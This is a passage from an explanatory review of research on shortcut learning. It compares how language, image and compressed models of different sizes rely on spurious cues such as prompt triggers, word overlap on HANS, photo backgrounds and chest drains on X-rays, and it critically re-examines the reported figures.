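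A fairer comparison would fine-tune the large model on skewed data too. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar experiment, which used reinforcement learning to train a model that reasons in writing before it answers questions about what other people believe. The dataset contained a shortcut to the answers. Another language model rated the logical consistency of the model's reasoning at 4.5 out of 10 before this training and 1.0 after. General models may therefore lose much of their advantage when they are trained on a dataset that contains shortcuts.

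### Triggers in the prompt

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models acquire shortcuts from a prompt. Their prompts contained four solved examples, such as film reviews labeled positive or negative. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the end of every example with one of the two labels. They added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label, so a model that relied on it would answer incorrectly.

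They used GPT-2 and OPT, a family of models from Meta. These are the results for OPT, averaged over three sentiment datasets and one of offensive posts:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Drop with word trigger | Drop with sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
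| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

The triggers lowered accuracy only slightly when they appeared only in the prompt or only in the test review, so the drops come from the link between trigger and label. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models exploit these shortcuts more. The averages support this only for the word trigger, and mostly because of the largest model. With the sentence trigger, all four models lost about 30 points, and the two larger ones were still slightly more accurate than the smaller ones (57% against 52% to 55%).

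With the word trigger, the smaller version of GPT-2 lost 1 point on average across the sentiment datasets, and the larger version lost 34. But the smaller version scored about 50%, which is chance, even without the trigger. It had apparently learned neither the task nor the trigger from the examples. OPT-1.3B, which is bigger than both, lost only 10 points on the same datasets.

The trend was reversed in a second task, where the models had to find a director's name in a question about films. Markers surrounded the director's name in the prompt but an actor's name in the test question. When the marker was a word, OPT-1.3B lost 15.6 points and OPT-13B lost 6.6. Tang and colleagues say that larger models did worse in this task too, but their figures for OPT don't show it.

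The experiment does show that a model can pick up a shortcut from very little evidence. In prompts with eight examples, including the trigger in one example did more damage than including it in four. This may be partly because the prompts were ambiguous. When the trigger always accompanies one label, only the label names "positive" and "negative" indicate which rule the user intends. Song and colleagues suggest that larger models are more vulnerable because they are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from examples. If so, the ability that makes few-shot prompts useful also makes models more likely to learn accidental patterns in them.

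### Prompted models on HANS

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested shortcuts that people didn't plant in the prompt. Three of their six tests use HANS examples, with one test for each HANS heuristic. The other three modify ordinary MNLI pairs. One adds a true statement containing a negation to the hypothesis, such as "and green is not red", another adds repeated phrases like "red is red" at the start or end of a sentence, and the last rewrites the premise in the style of the Bible.

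Some of the drops exceeded 40 points. With three solved MNLI examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo got 61.7% of ordinary MNLI pairs right, but only 9.3% of the cases where a premise contains the hypothesis as a complete clause without entailing it. Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models in Meta's Llama 2 family relied on shortcuts more, unless the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Averaging their scores over the three HANS heuristics gives a less clear picture (in percent):

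| Prompt | Model | MNLI | Heuristic right | Heuristic wrong | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | Llama 2 7B | 42.1 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 54.3 | 98.2 | 16.3 | 57.3 |
| | Llama 2 70B | 57.7 | 68.8 | 43.1 | 56.0 |
| | GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 |
| Three MNLI examples | Llama 2 7B | 40.2 | 58.6 | 56.0 | 57.3 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 59.1 | 92.4 | 24.3 | 58.4 |
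| | Llama 2 70B | 57.8 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 51.3 |
| | GPT-4 | 83.9 | 94.0 | 87.5 | 90.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no examples | Llama 2 7B | 48.0 | 65.8 | 40.7 | 53.3 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 56.3 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| | Llama 2 70B | 60.3 | 72.0 | 46.6 | 59.3 |
| | GPT-4 | 81.3 | 96.0 | 85.1 | 90.6 |

With three examples in the prompt, accuracy on the conflicting cases fell from 56.0% to 2.8% as model size increased. But the 7-billion-parameter model wasn't distinguishing the two kinds of case either. It got only 58.6% right where the heuristic works, so its average was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The 70-billion-parameter model answered "entailment" almost every time. All three Llama 2 models were poor at the task, and the main difference between them was how often they gave that answer. The same problem affected the HEUR scores of small fine-tuned models.

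Llama 3 provides better evidence that size can hurt. With only an instruction, its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions both averaged about 71%. The larger version did better on word overlap, but it got only 11.1% of cases right where the complete-clause heuristic gives the wrong answer, compared with 40.1% for the smaller version. It was less than five points better on cases where that heuristic works.

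Step-by-step reasoning helped most when the prompt had biased a model toward one answer. Adding written reasoning to the three examples raised the largest Llama 2 model's accuracy on the conflicting cases from 2.8% to 52.9%. Its average rose from 51.3% to 64.0%, but GPT-4's average hardly changed.

GPT-4 was still affected by other cues. With only an instruction, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when the researchers added the negated statement to the hypothesis. It also predicted contradiction more often, as a model would if it treated negation as a sign of contradiction. The test may exaggerate the problem, because a premise about the Old Testament doesn't establish whether green is red, and a careful reader could reasonably call such a hypothesis neutral.

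### Which examples go into the prompt

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy depended heavily on which examples it was given. On HANS cases where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, it got 83.8% right with no examples, 38.7% with three random MNLI examples and 90.3% with three examples from the same part of HANS. It is unlikely to have learned the overlap heuristic from the MNLI examples, because only about 0.6% of MNLI training pairs have complete word overlap, and three random pairs would include one about 2% of the time. More likely, the MNLI examples made the model answer "entailment" more often, since its accuracy rose from 69.5% to 93.3% on cases where that was correct.

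Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2021, is the main case in which scale seemed to help on HANS. Its average accuracy, compared with that of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, was:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-2 | Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 51.6% |
| One | 49.9% | 60.0% |
| Several | 49.8% | 73.2% |

Without examples, the huge model did no better than guessing. This was partly a formatting problem, since it assigned only 70% of its probability to the two permitted answers, "True" and "False". Two examples raised this to 100%. Accuracy also improved with longer pretraining. This trend is cleaner evidence than the comparison with GPT-2 because the model's size stays the same throughout pretraining.

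The examples came from HANS itself, but from different types of sentence than the one being tested. Adding more of them tended to lower accuracy, except in the largest and longest-trained models. When the developers allowed examples of the same type, accuracy rose with the number of examples. In-context learning thus shares a problem with fine-tuning, since the model does best on cases that resemble its examples.

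Some of the gain also came from correcting a bias toward one answer. Using only entailment examples in a two-example prompt raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73%, and moving the threshold between the two answers raised it to 78.6%. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, adding a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's HANS score from 82% to 87% but cut its MNLI score from 91% to 75%, because the model rejected entailment more often.

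Megatron-Turing NLG reached 73% and the largest Llama 2 model only 51%, possibly because their few-shot examples came from different sources. HANS examples show that word overlap can mislead, which MNLI examples seldom do. Fine-tuned small models also benefit from HANS examples, so a few-shot score obtained with them isn't comparable to the score of a BERT-base that has seen only MNLI.

### Sentence structure as a shortcut

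Large models can also learn subtler cues than a trigger word. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied links between a sentence's structure and its topic. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of general models, on 21,606 factual statements, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work. Each kind of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. At test time, they put some facts into the sequence used for another kind, for example a fact about a country into the sequence for genres.

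| OLMo-2 Instruct | Usual structure | Structure of another subject | Usual subject, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93% | 42% | 53% |
| 7B | 92% | 51% | 75% |
| 13B | 94% | 40% | 84% |

All three models lost between 41 and 54 points when the statement used another subject's structure, and the loss did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Larger models handled paraphrases better, unless the paraphrase used another subject's structure. They also answered correctly about 90% of the time when antonyms reversed the statement's meaning. But accuracy was 24% or less when random words filled the same grammatical slots, so structure alone was not enough to produce correct answers.

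Shaib and colleagues worded the training sentences vaguely to avoid hints about the subject other than sentence structure. For example, one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another, so a reader could tell whether to name a country or a genre only from the thing itself. The experiment therefore shows that models of all three sizes can learn a link between structure and subject when it is always reliable, but not that they rely on it over a clear statement of what the user wants.

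Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models that they hadn't fine-tuned. They sorted instruction templates by whether GPT-4o classified tweet sentiment correctly with the original wording, then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. The model's accuracy was 69% with the templates that had worked and 36% with those that had failed. This is weak evidence for the shortcut, because a template that failed with its original wording will probably fail with synonyms too, whatever the reason. They call the GPT-4o results speculative, since they don't know whether it trained on the templates, and they tested no reasoning models.

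### Surface patterns and meaning

*Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination* (Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani, 2025) suggests that models learn surface patterns and changes in meaning differently. The researchers fine-tuned 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on about 11,000 requests and answers. They corrupted between a quarter and all of the answers by reversing the letters, reversing the word order, swapping in an answer to another question, or writing an answer that contradicted the request.

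Surprisingly, when only a quarter of the training answers were written backwards, the models wrote nearly all of their own answers backwards. The same share of irrelevant answers had much less effect, and the models still got about 80% of test questions right. Their answers became almost completely irrelevant only when every training answer was irrelevant.

The contrast fits the theory that networks learn easy features first, although none of these corruptions is a shortcut, because nothing in the request predicts which answers are corrupt. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models remained more accurate after training on reversed words, but with contradictory answers, larger models learned the bad pattern more readily. A model has to understand a request to contradict it, so a more capable model can learn more complicated bad behavior. All 23 models are small, however, and the trend may not continue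 in models hundreds of times larger.

### Newer models

GPT-4 and Llama 2 are several generations old, and tests of newer models tend to use harder material than HANS. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms to measure belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds plausible. Six models judged logical validity correctly more than 95% of the time, and the best models' judgments barely depended on whether the conclusion was believable. One of the best was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, so resistance to this shortcut doesn't require the largest models.

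On difficult inference, current models seem to answer "uncertain" too often, whereas a model that followed the overlap heuristic would accept conclusions too easily. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3, on problems that require several logical steps. When the models wrongly answered "uncertain", it was usually because they derived some correct facts but stopped before reaching the conclusion. Asking for short reasoning before the answer made almost no difference on the two hardest sets (80.9% against 80.0%, and 65.0% against 65.4%). These problems don't test for shortcuts, but the results suggest that step-by-step prompts no longer help as reliably as they did with Llama 2.

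The most capable models still do worse when familiar words are replaced. *Caliper* (2026) reports that nine frontier models lost 29.6 points on one set of questions about causes and hypothetical events, and 18.0 on another, when researchers replaced the nouns. Smaller models that the researchers ran locally lost 27.0 and 11.1 points. The frontier models could lose more because they started higher, at 90% to 96% on the first set. Replacing a noun can also remove knowledge that the question needs, since nobody can say what would happen if a person touched an unknown object. The losses are therefore an upper limit on shortcut use, but they give no sign that it disappears in larger models.

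Longer problems also allow new shortcuts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes models that handled arithmetic as if the order of operations didn't matter. This shortcut worked on problems with a fixed layout and failed when researchers shuffled the premises.

### Small models or fine-tuned models?

The evidence that small models rely more on shortcuts is strongest when comparing a BERT-sized model fine-tuned on a dataset with artifacts to a capable general model that works from an instruction. The fine-tuned model is much more likely to follow the artifacts. On HANS, BERT-base scores 52% and GPT-4 scores about 90%, a difference too large to be explained by the choice of prompt. It hardly matters to someone choosing between the two whether the difference comes from size, pretraining or the lack of fine-tuning.

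The evidence that size alone reduces reliance on shortcuts is much weaker. Larger models do better on HANS after fine-tuning on the same data, provided their pretraining is good enough, but prompted models don't improve as regularly with size. OPT models of four sizes were about equally vulnerable to a trigger sentence, and OLMo-2 learned the link between structure and subject at every size. Changing three examples in the prompt can also change a general model's answer to the same question. Anyone who uses its answers to train a smaller model should therefore check both the prompt and the data for accidental patterns.

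## Background cues in image models of different sizes

The background of a photograph is a natural shortcut for image models. Whether a larger model relies on it less depends on the training method and what the model learned beforehand.

### Size with and without pretraining

Pham and colleagues varied the depth and width of three image networks (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet) and of BERT. They started some models from pretrained weights and others from random ones, then trained them all in the ordinary way, without group labels, until the models fit nearly all of the training data.

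On Waterbirds, larger pretrained networks had lower worst-group error, with ResNet152's about 18% lower than ResNet18's, though it is unclear whether that means percentage points or a share of the smaller network's error. Larger pretrained BERTs also did better on the worst group in MNLI. Size made little difference on CelebA, whether the task was to detect blond hair or to detect lipstick, for which earrings are a misleading cue. Size did not help on any dataset when the models started from random weights. Larger pretrained networks may do better on Waterbirds but not CelebA because ImageNet, the usual pretraining set for image models, includes dozens of bird species but no hair colors, so a larger pretrained network starts out better at recognizing birds.

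Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite effect of size, but they upweighted the minority groups. Upweighting mainly helps small models, which don't get this advantage from ordinary training.

Pham and colleagues also repeated the earlier Waterbirds setup, in which a fixed ResNet18 supplies the image features and only the classifier on top grows. With ordinary training, worst-group error fell at first, then stayed around 50% once the classifier had more than 1,000 features. Only enlarging the pretrained network kept helping, probably because a larger network can recognize birds better, whereas a larger classifier still receives the same image features.

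A larger model is still a poor substitute for training with group labels. Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds for ordinary training and cite 84.6% for group DRO, which uses group labels to concentrate training on whichever group has the highest loss.

### Architecture and pretraining data

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared two architectures. A convolutional network builds up its view of an image from small neighborhoods, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. They pretrained each model on either 12.8 million or 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, then fine-tuned it on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Worst-group accuracy was:

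| Model | Parameters | 12.8 million pictures | 1.3 million pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6M | 71.7% | 41.8% |
| Transformer, small | 21.8M | 85.5% | 46.7% |
| Transformer, base | 86.1M | 89.3% | 44.6% |
| Convolutional, R50x1 | 23.5M | 75.1% | 63.5% |
| Convolutional, R101x1 | 42.5M | 77.5% | 64.9% |
| Convolutional, R50x3 | 211M | 80.5% | 60.3% |

With the larger pretraining set, the base transformer beat a convolutional network more than twice its size by 9 points. Pretraining mattered even more, since the tiny transformer with the larger set did 27 points better than the base transformer with the smaller set, despite having a fifteenth of the parameters. Model size helped consistently only with the larger set. The transformers' two pretraining runs also altered the training images differently, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference.

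The base transformer fit every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land, and still did well on new ones. So memorizing the exceptions doesn't have to ruin worst-group accuracy, which is what the two-cue theory predicts for a model that already detects the real feature well.

Ghosal and colleagues also pasted each bird onto both kinds of background and counted how often a correct answer stayed the same. It did for 93.9% of birds with the base transformer and 92.9% with the largest convolutional network, a much smaller difference than in worst-group accuracy. But the test used 11,788 birds, the total in the Waterbirds training, validation and test sets, so it probably included birds that the models had memorized, which would inflate both scores.

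### Small networks as detectors of misleading images

A small network's dependence on shortcuts can be useful for debiasing. Sanh and colleagues used the mistakes of a tiny BERT to find sentence pairs on which shortcuts fail, and a method called learning from failure does something similar for images. It trains a detector network alongside the main network, and trains the main network more heavily on images that the detector classifies poorly.

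*Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors of different sizes, always with a ResNet18 as the main network. The task was to judge age from photographs of faces, with gender as the spurious feature.

| Detector | Detector, ordinary images | Detector, conflicting images | Main network, conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer perceptron | 96.3% | 57.0% | 66.6% |
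| Four convolutional layers | 95.5% | 58.0% | 64.4% |
| ResNet18 | 99.5% | 74.0% | 60.7% |

The perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, was the best detector because it failed on more of the conflicting images. A larger network can learn or memorize these images and then no longer flag them, a problem that *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (2021) also describes. The main network's scores varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, so the order of the two simplest detectors is uncertain. The experiment used faces, so the result may not apply to backgrounds.

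A detector doesn't have to be small if it is trained only briefly. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) trains a detector with the same architecture as the main model for only one epoch, and *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) also uses a short training run, so both detectors learn the easy feature and little else.

However, finding the conflicting images doesn't guarantee a better model. When only 1% of Waterbirds training images conflicted with the background shortcut, learning from failure raised accuracy on conflicting test images from 37.9% to 62.2%. But accuracy on the whole test set, which is half conflicting images, fell from 64.3% to 61.7%, so accuracy on the other half must have dropped from about 91% to 61%.

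### Image-text models and removed backgrounds

CLIP is a general model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a swan", so it needs no training on the task. It still links birds to their surroundings, even without training on the Waterbirds dataset. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land.

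Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, measured how much CLIP improves when the background is removed. They used a separate model to outline the objects in each picture, put the main object on plain gray, and cropped and enlarged the result. The table compares a ResNet50 version of CLIP with the much larger ViT-L/14 version. It shows worst-group accuracy for the first two tests and ordinary accuracy for the third.

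| Test | ResNet50, original | ResNet50, gray | ViT-L/14, original | ViT-L/14, gray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.9% | 92.5% | 83.6% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars (cars in city or country scenes) | 64.8% | 100% | 87.2% | 100% |
| ImageNet-9 (objects on unrelated backgrounds) | 81.1% | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |

Without the background, the larger model's lead shrank from about 11 points to 3.5 on Waterbirds and disappeared on UrbanCars, so most of its lead on those tests seems to come from being less easily misled by the background. On ImageNet-9, the lead fell only from 10.8 points to 9.6, so there the larger model was mainly better at recognizing objects.

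The two models differ in architecture as well as size. The gray images may make both look better than they are, because enlarging an object makes it easier to recognize. The procedure also used the correct answer, which a real user wouldn't have, to choose which outlined object to keep.

### Are unusual backgrounds to blame?

All three tests used images of objects pasted onto backgrounds. CounterAnimal, which Qizhou Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead uses real wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal. It compares accuracy on typical backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, with accuracy on less common ones, such as polar bears on dirt.

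According to Rubinstein and colleagues, the gap between the two sets is 15 points for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and about 10 for a CLIP model of the same design trained on another dataset, DataComp. Training data can therefore affect the gap even when model size is fixed. A larger CLIP model, ViT-H/14, has a gap of about 6 points, but it was trained on yet another dataset, so we can't tell from these results whether its size is responsible.

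If the background causes these gaps, removing it should close them. Removing it reduced the gap for OpenAI's model from 15.0 to 8.5 points, but barely changed the gaps for the DataComp model and ViT-H/14, which stayed at about 10 and 6 points. The photographs with unusual backgrounds therefore seem to be harder for other reasons too. For example, the animals in them might be farther away or in less familiar poses.

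Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) make a similar objection in *Concept Regions Matter*. They point out that CounterAnimal sorts images partly by CLIP's own accuracy, so its harder set would tend to collect images that are difficult for any reason. They also measured what each wrong answer depended on. The version of CLIP they used misclassified 32.1% of the easier set and 46.6% of the harder one, but the background drove only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors, or about 2.0 and 3.4 errors per 100 images. By this measure, background-driven errors account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In many of the other errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

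### A direct measure of background-driven errors

To identify the cause of an error, Agarwal and colleagues first group the patches of an image by how similar CLIP's internal representations of them are. They then hide one group k at a time from the model's attention. If s is the similarity between the image and a description, and sₖ is the similarity with group k hidden, the group's weight is

wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ)

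These weights form a map of the areas that supported the answer. A wrong answer counts as background-driven if its map overlaps mainly with the background.

Agarwal and colleagues applied this to their own test set, COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. The table shows results for these 33,000 images. Its last column is each model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that were background-driven.

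| Model | Training data | Accuracy | Share of errors driven by background | Such errors per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5 |
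| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8 |

Larger models made fewer errors overall than smaller models trained on the same data, but about as many errors caused by the background. ViT-bigG's image network is about six times the size of ViT-L's, yet both made 6.8 such errors per 100 images.

Model size helped a little more when the researchers shrank the objects. The LAION models then made about 25, 23 and 22 background-driven errors per 100 images, from the smallest model to the largest. All three figures are much higher than before, but they may be inflated because a smaller object leaves more background for the map to overlap with.

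The evidence is mixed for Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that better training data and smaller patches reduce background reliance. The background-driven share ranged only from 15.7% to 17.1% among ViT-L/14 models trained on four datasets. Changing from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches lowered the share from 23.6% to 14.2% with DataComp, but raised it from 14.0% to 15.6% with OpenAI's data.

Because the method counts only errors, it misses cases where a model uses the background to reach the right answer. CLIP, for example, correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the water around it. Disturbing the background of images that a model gets right can reveal such cases. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise to the background in photographs of loggerhead turtles, and accuracy fell from 96.9% to 23.1% for ResNet-50 and from 84.6% to 30.8%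 for a CLIP model. One class is too little evidence to rank the two models, but both clearly depended on the background.

### Chat models that accept images

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested general chat models that can answer questions about photographs. It examined whether they recognize an object less often without its usual surroundings, and whether they report an absent object when those surroundings are present. Llama 3.2, for example, recognized fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as warehouses.

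SpurLens automates the search for such cues. GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear with an object, and a detection model ranks photographs by how clearly each one is visible. The chat model then answers yes-or-no questions about the object for the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking. The cue with the largest difference represents that object. These are the average results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes:

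| Model | Object recognized, cue present | Object recognized, cue absent | False detection, cue present | False detection, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

All five models depended on context, but the results provide little evidence about the effect of size, because the four open models have similar numbers of parameters and OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o-mini's. Hosseini and colleagues also warn against using the results to compare models directly. Qwen3.5, released in 2026, had the smallest recognition gap on COCO, but its gap on a set of ImageNet classes was 13.8 points, compared with 6.7 for the older Qwen2-VL.

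Choosing the largest of many differences exaggerates the effect. Suppose a model recognizes 95% of objects whether or not a cue is present. With 50 photographs in each group, as in the ImageNet test, the difference for each cue would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the largest of 32 differences could be sizable by chance. Hosseini and colleagues report that their gaps exceed a random baseline, which suggests that chance doesn't fully explain them.

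When prompted to focus on key details and avoid misleading background cues, all three models tested this way reported absent objects more often in photographs with the cue. LLaVA's false detection rate rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. The errors come at least partly from how the models process images, because simple classifiers trained only on the output of an image encoder, the part that turns pictures into numbers, also had a gap of about 6 points.

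### Training a classifier on a general model

Developers often use a general image model by training a small classifier on its output, and this classifier can learn spurious correlations in the task's dataset. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images with strong and weak spurious cues. To correct for overall ability, it measured whether a model did better on the weak-cue images than its accuracy on the strong-cue images would predict. By this measure, CLIP became significantly less robust after the researchers trained a linear classifier on top of it with ImageNet labels, even though CLIP's image network stayed fixed.

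Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found the same contrast. CLIP was less affected by spurious cues when it compared images with text descriptions than when a linear classifier used its image features. Larger versions did better than smaller ones. However, the text-based method had more trouble with ambiguous words such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine.

Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer, from the features of a version of CLIP made for skin images. The classifier treated a red tint as evidence against melanoma. Adding red to the images lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other cases from 68.1% to 82.8%. CLIP's broad training did not prevent the classifier from learning this shortcut.

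### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A chest drain on an X-ray usually means that doctors have already diagnosed a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. An untreated collapse can be life-threatening. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a DenseNet-121, a network with about 8 million parameters, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network missed had no drain.

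The radiologist then labeled the drains in the test set and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, so the overall score came mostly from patients who no longer needed the diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found the same pattern in this collection and another, CheXpert.

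For a hospital that wants to find untreated patients, 0.77 is the relevant figure, whatever the cause. But the difference of 0.17 doesn't measure how much the network relied on drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that X-rays with drains had high-quality labels, and patients with drains may have had larger collapses, so even a network that ignored drains might do better on these cases. CounterAnimal and all other tests that compare different natural photographs have the same limitation. They show which cases a model gets wrong, but not whether the background caused the errors, unless researchers match the two groups on everything else that makes an image difficult.

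Such controls are hard to arrange with real X-rays, partly because collections often don't record drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) builds training sets in which 75% of positive cases have a drain. For CheXpert, the researchers had to train a second network to detect drains, and they discarded the X-rays on which it was uncertain. The detector had an AUC of 0.84 on a test set of only 60 images, so some of the remaining labels are probably wrong.

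Remedies other than a larger network may also work. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that first outlines the lungs, then checks for a collapse both in the lungs as a whole and in the small areas most likely to show one. It performed about equally well on x-rays with and without chest tubes.

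## Compressed models compared with their originals and with undistilled baselines

If a compressed model relies on a shortcut more than its original does, only a comparison with an undistilled baseline can show whether its smaller size or the compression is responsible.

### BERT-base and its smaller versions

Du and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and several smaller versions of it on three tasks, always for five epochs, and averaged three runs. They used HANS to test for shortcuts in MNLI and PAWS to test for them in the Quora question pairs. In the third task, FEVER, a model judges whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The wording of the claim is often a clue to the label, so they tested on two "symmetric" sets designed to remove that clue.

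Their measure starts from the share of its accuracy that a model loses on the shortcut test:

Δ = (ordinary accuracy − shortcut-test accuracy) / ordinary accuracy

The relative bias is the compressed model's Δ divided by BERT-base's, so a value above 1 means that the compressed model loses more. On MNLI and HANS, BERT-base scores 84.2% and 59.8%, which gives a Δ of 0.290. DistilBERT scores 82.3% and 51.2%, which gives 0.378 and a relative bias of about 1.30 (the paper prints 1.289). All four smaller models in this table have 66 million parameters:

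| Model | Distilled? | MNLI | HANS | FEVER symmetric sets | PAWS (Wikipedia) | Average relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | No | 84.2 | 59.8 | 58.9, 64.5 | 48.9 | 1 |
| DistilBERT | Yes | 82.3 | 51.2 | 51.9, 60.4 | 48.1 | 1.159 |
| MiniLM | Yes | 83.1 | 51.4 | 53.4, 60.7 | 46.8 | 1.162 |
| First six layers of BERT-base | No | 80.8 | 51.6 | 52.6, 60.4 | 46.0 | 1.155 |
| Six layers pretrained from scratch | No | 81.6 | 52.2 | 54.7, 62.6 | 46.4 | 1.130 |

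All four models are less robust than BERT-base. Du and colleagues also conclude that compression itself plays a significant role, because the distilled models have a higher average bias than the undistilled ones. The evidence for this is thin. DistilBERT and the truncated BERT differ by only 0.004, and all four models score between 51% and 52% on HANS, where guessing scores 50%, so HANS can't show which of them relies on the shortcut most.

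The ratio also makes a model look more biased if it does better on the ordinary task. If MiniLM had the truncated model's HANS score, its relative bias on MNLI would still be 1.31, compared with 1.25 for the truncated model, because it is better at MNLI. Results on the other tests conflict. The model pretrained from scratch beats both distilled models by one to three points on the symmetric FEVER sets, but these have only 712 examples each, so a single score has a standard error of almost two points. On the 8,000 PAWS pairs from Wikipedia, DistilBERT does better than either undistilled model.

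### Pruning

Pruning shrinks a model by removing parts of it. Du and colleagues removed the weights closest to zero during fine-tuning, until a chosen share was gone:

| Weights removed | MNLI | HANS | Average relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 59.8 | 1 |
| 20% | 84.4 | 55.5 | 1.088 |
| 40% | 84.0 | 54.7 | 1.101 |
| 60% | 83.4 | 52.8 | 1.132 |
| 70% | 81.8 | 52.2 | 1.127 |

Removing a fifth of the weights did not lower accuracy on MNLI but lowered it by four points on HANS. Removing 28 of BERT-base's 144 attention heads, which combine information from different words, had a similar effect, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed both losses.

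However, every row is compared with the same three runs of BERT-base, and HANS scores vary so much between runs that some of the initial drop could be due to chance. The further decline as more weights are removed doesn't depend on those runs.

BERT-base with 40% of its weights pruned has about as many parameters as DistilBERT. It scores higher on HANS than the six-layer model pretrained from scratch (54.7% against 52.2%) and has a lower average bias. A compressed model can therefore be more robust than a small model trained without help from a large one. The pruned model keeps all twelve layers, though, so it may not run much faster than the original.

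Du and colleagues also compared accuracy on MNLI's hard subset and on the remaining, easy examples. Accuracy was 16.1 points higher on the easy examples with 40% of the weights removed, and 22.7 points higher with 85% removed. They describe this as overfitting to the shortcut examples, but a model that had only become worse at inference would also fail on the hard examples first.

### Distillation during fine-tuning

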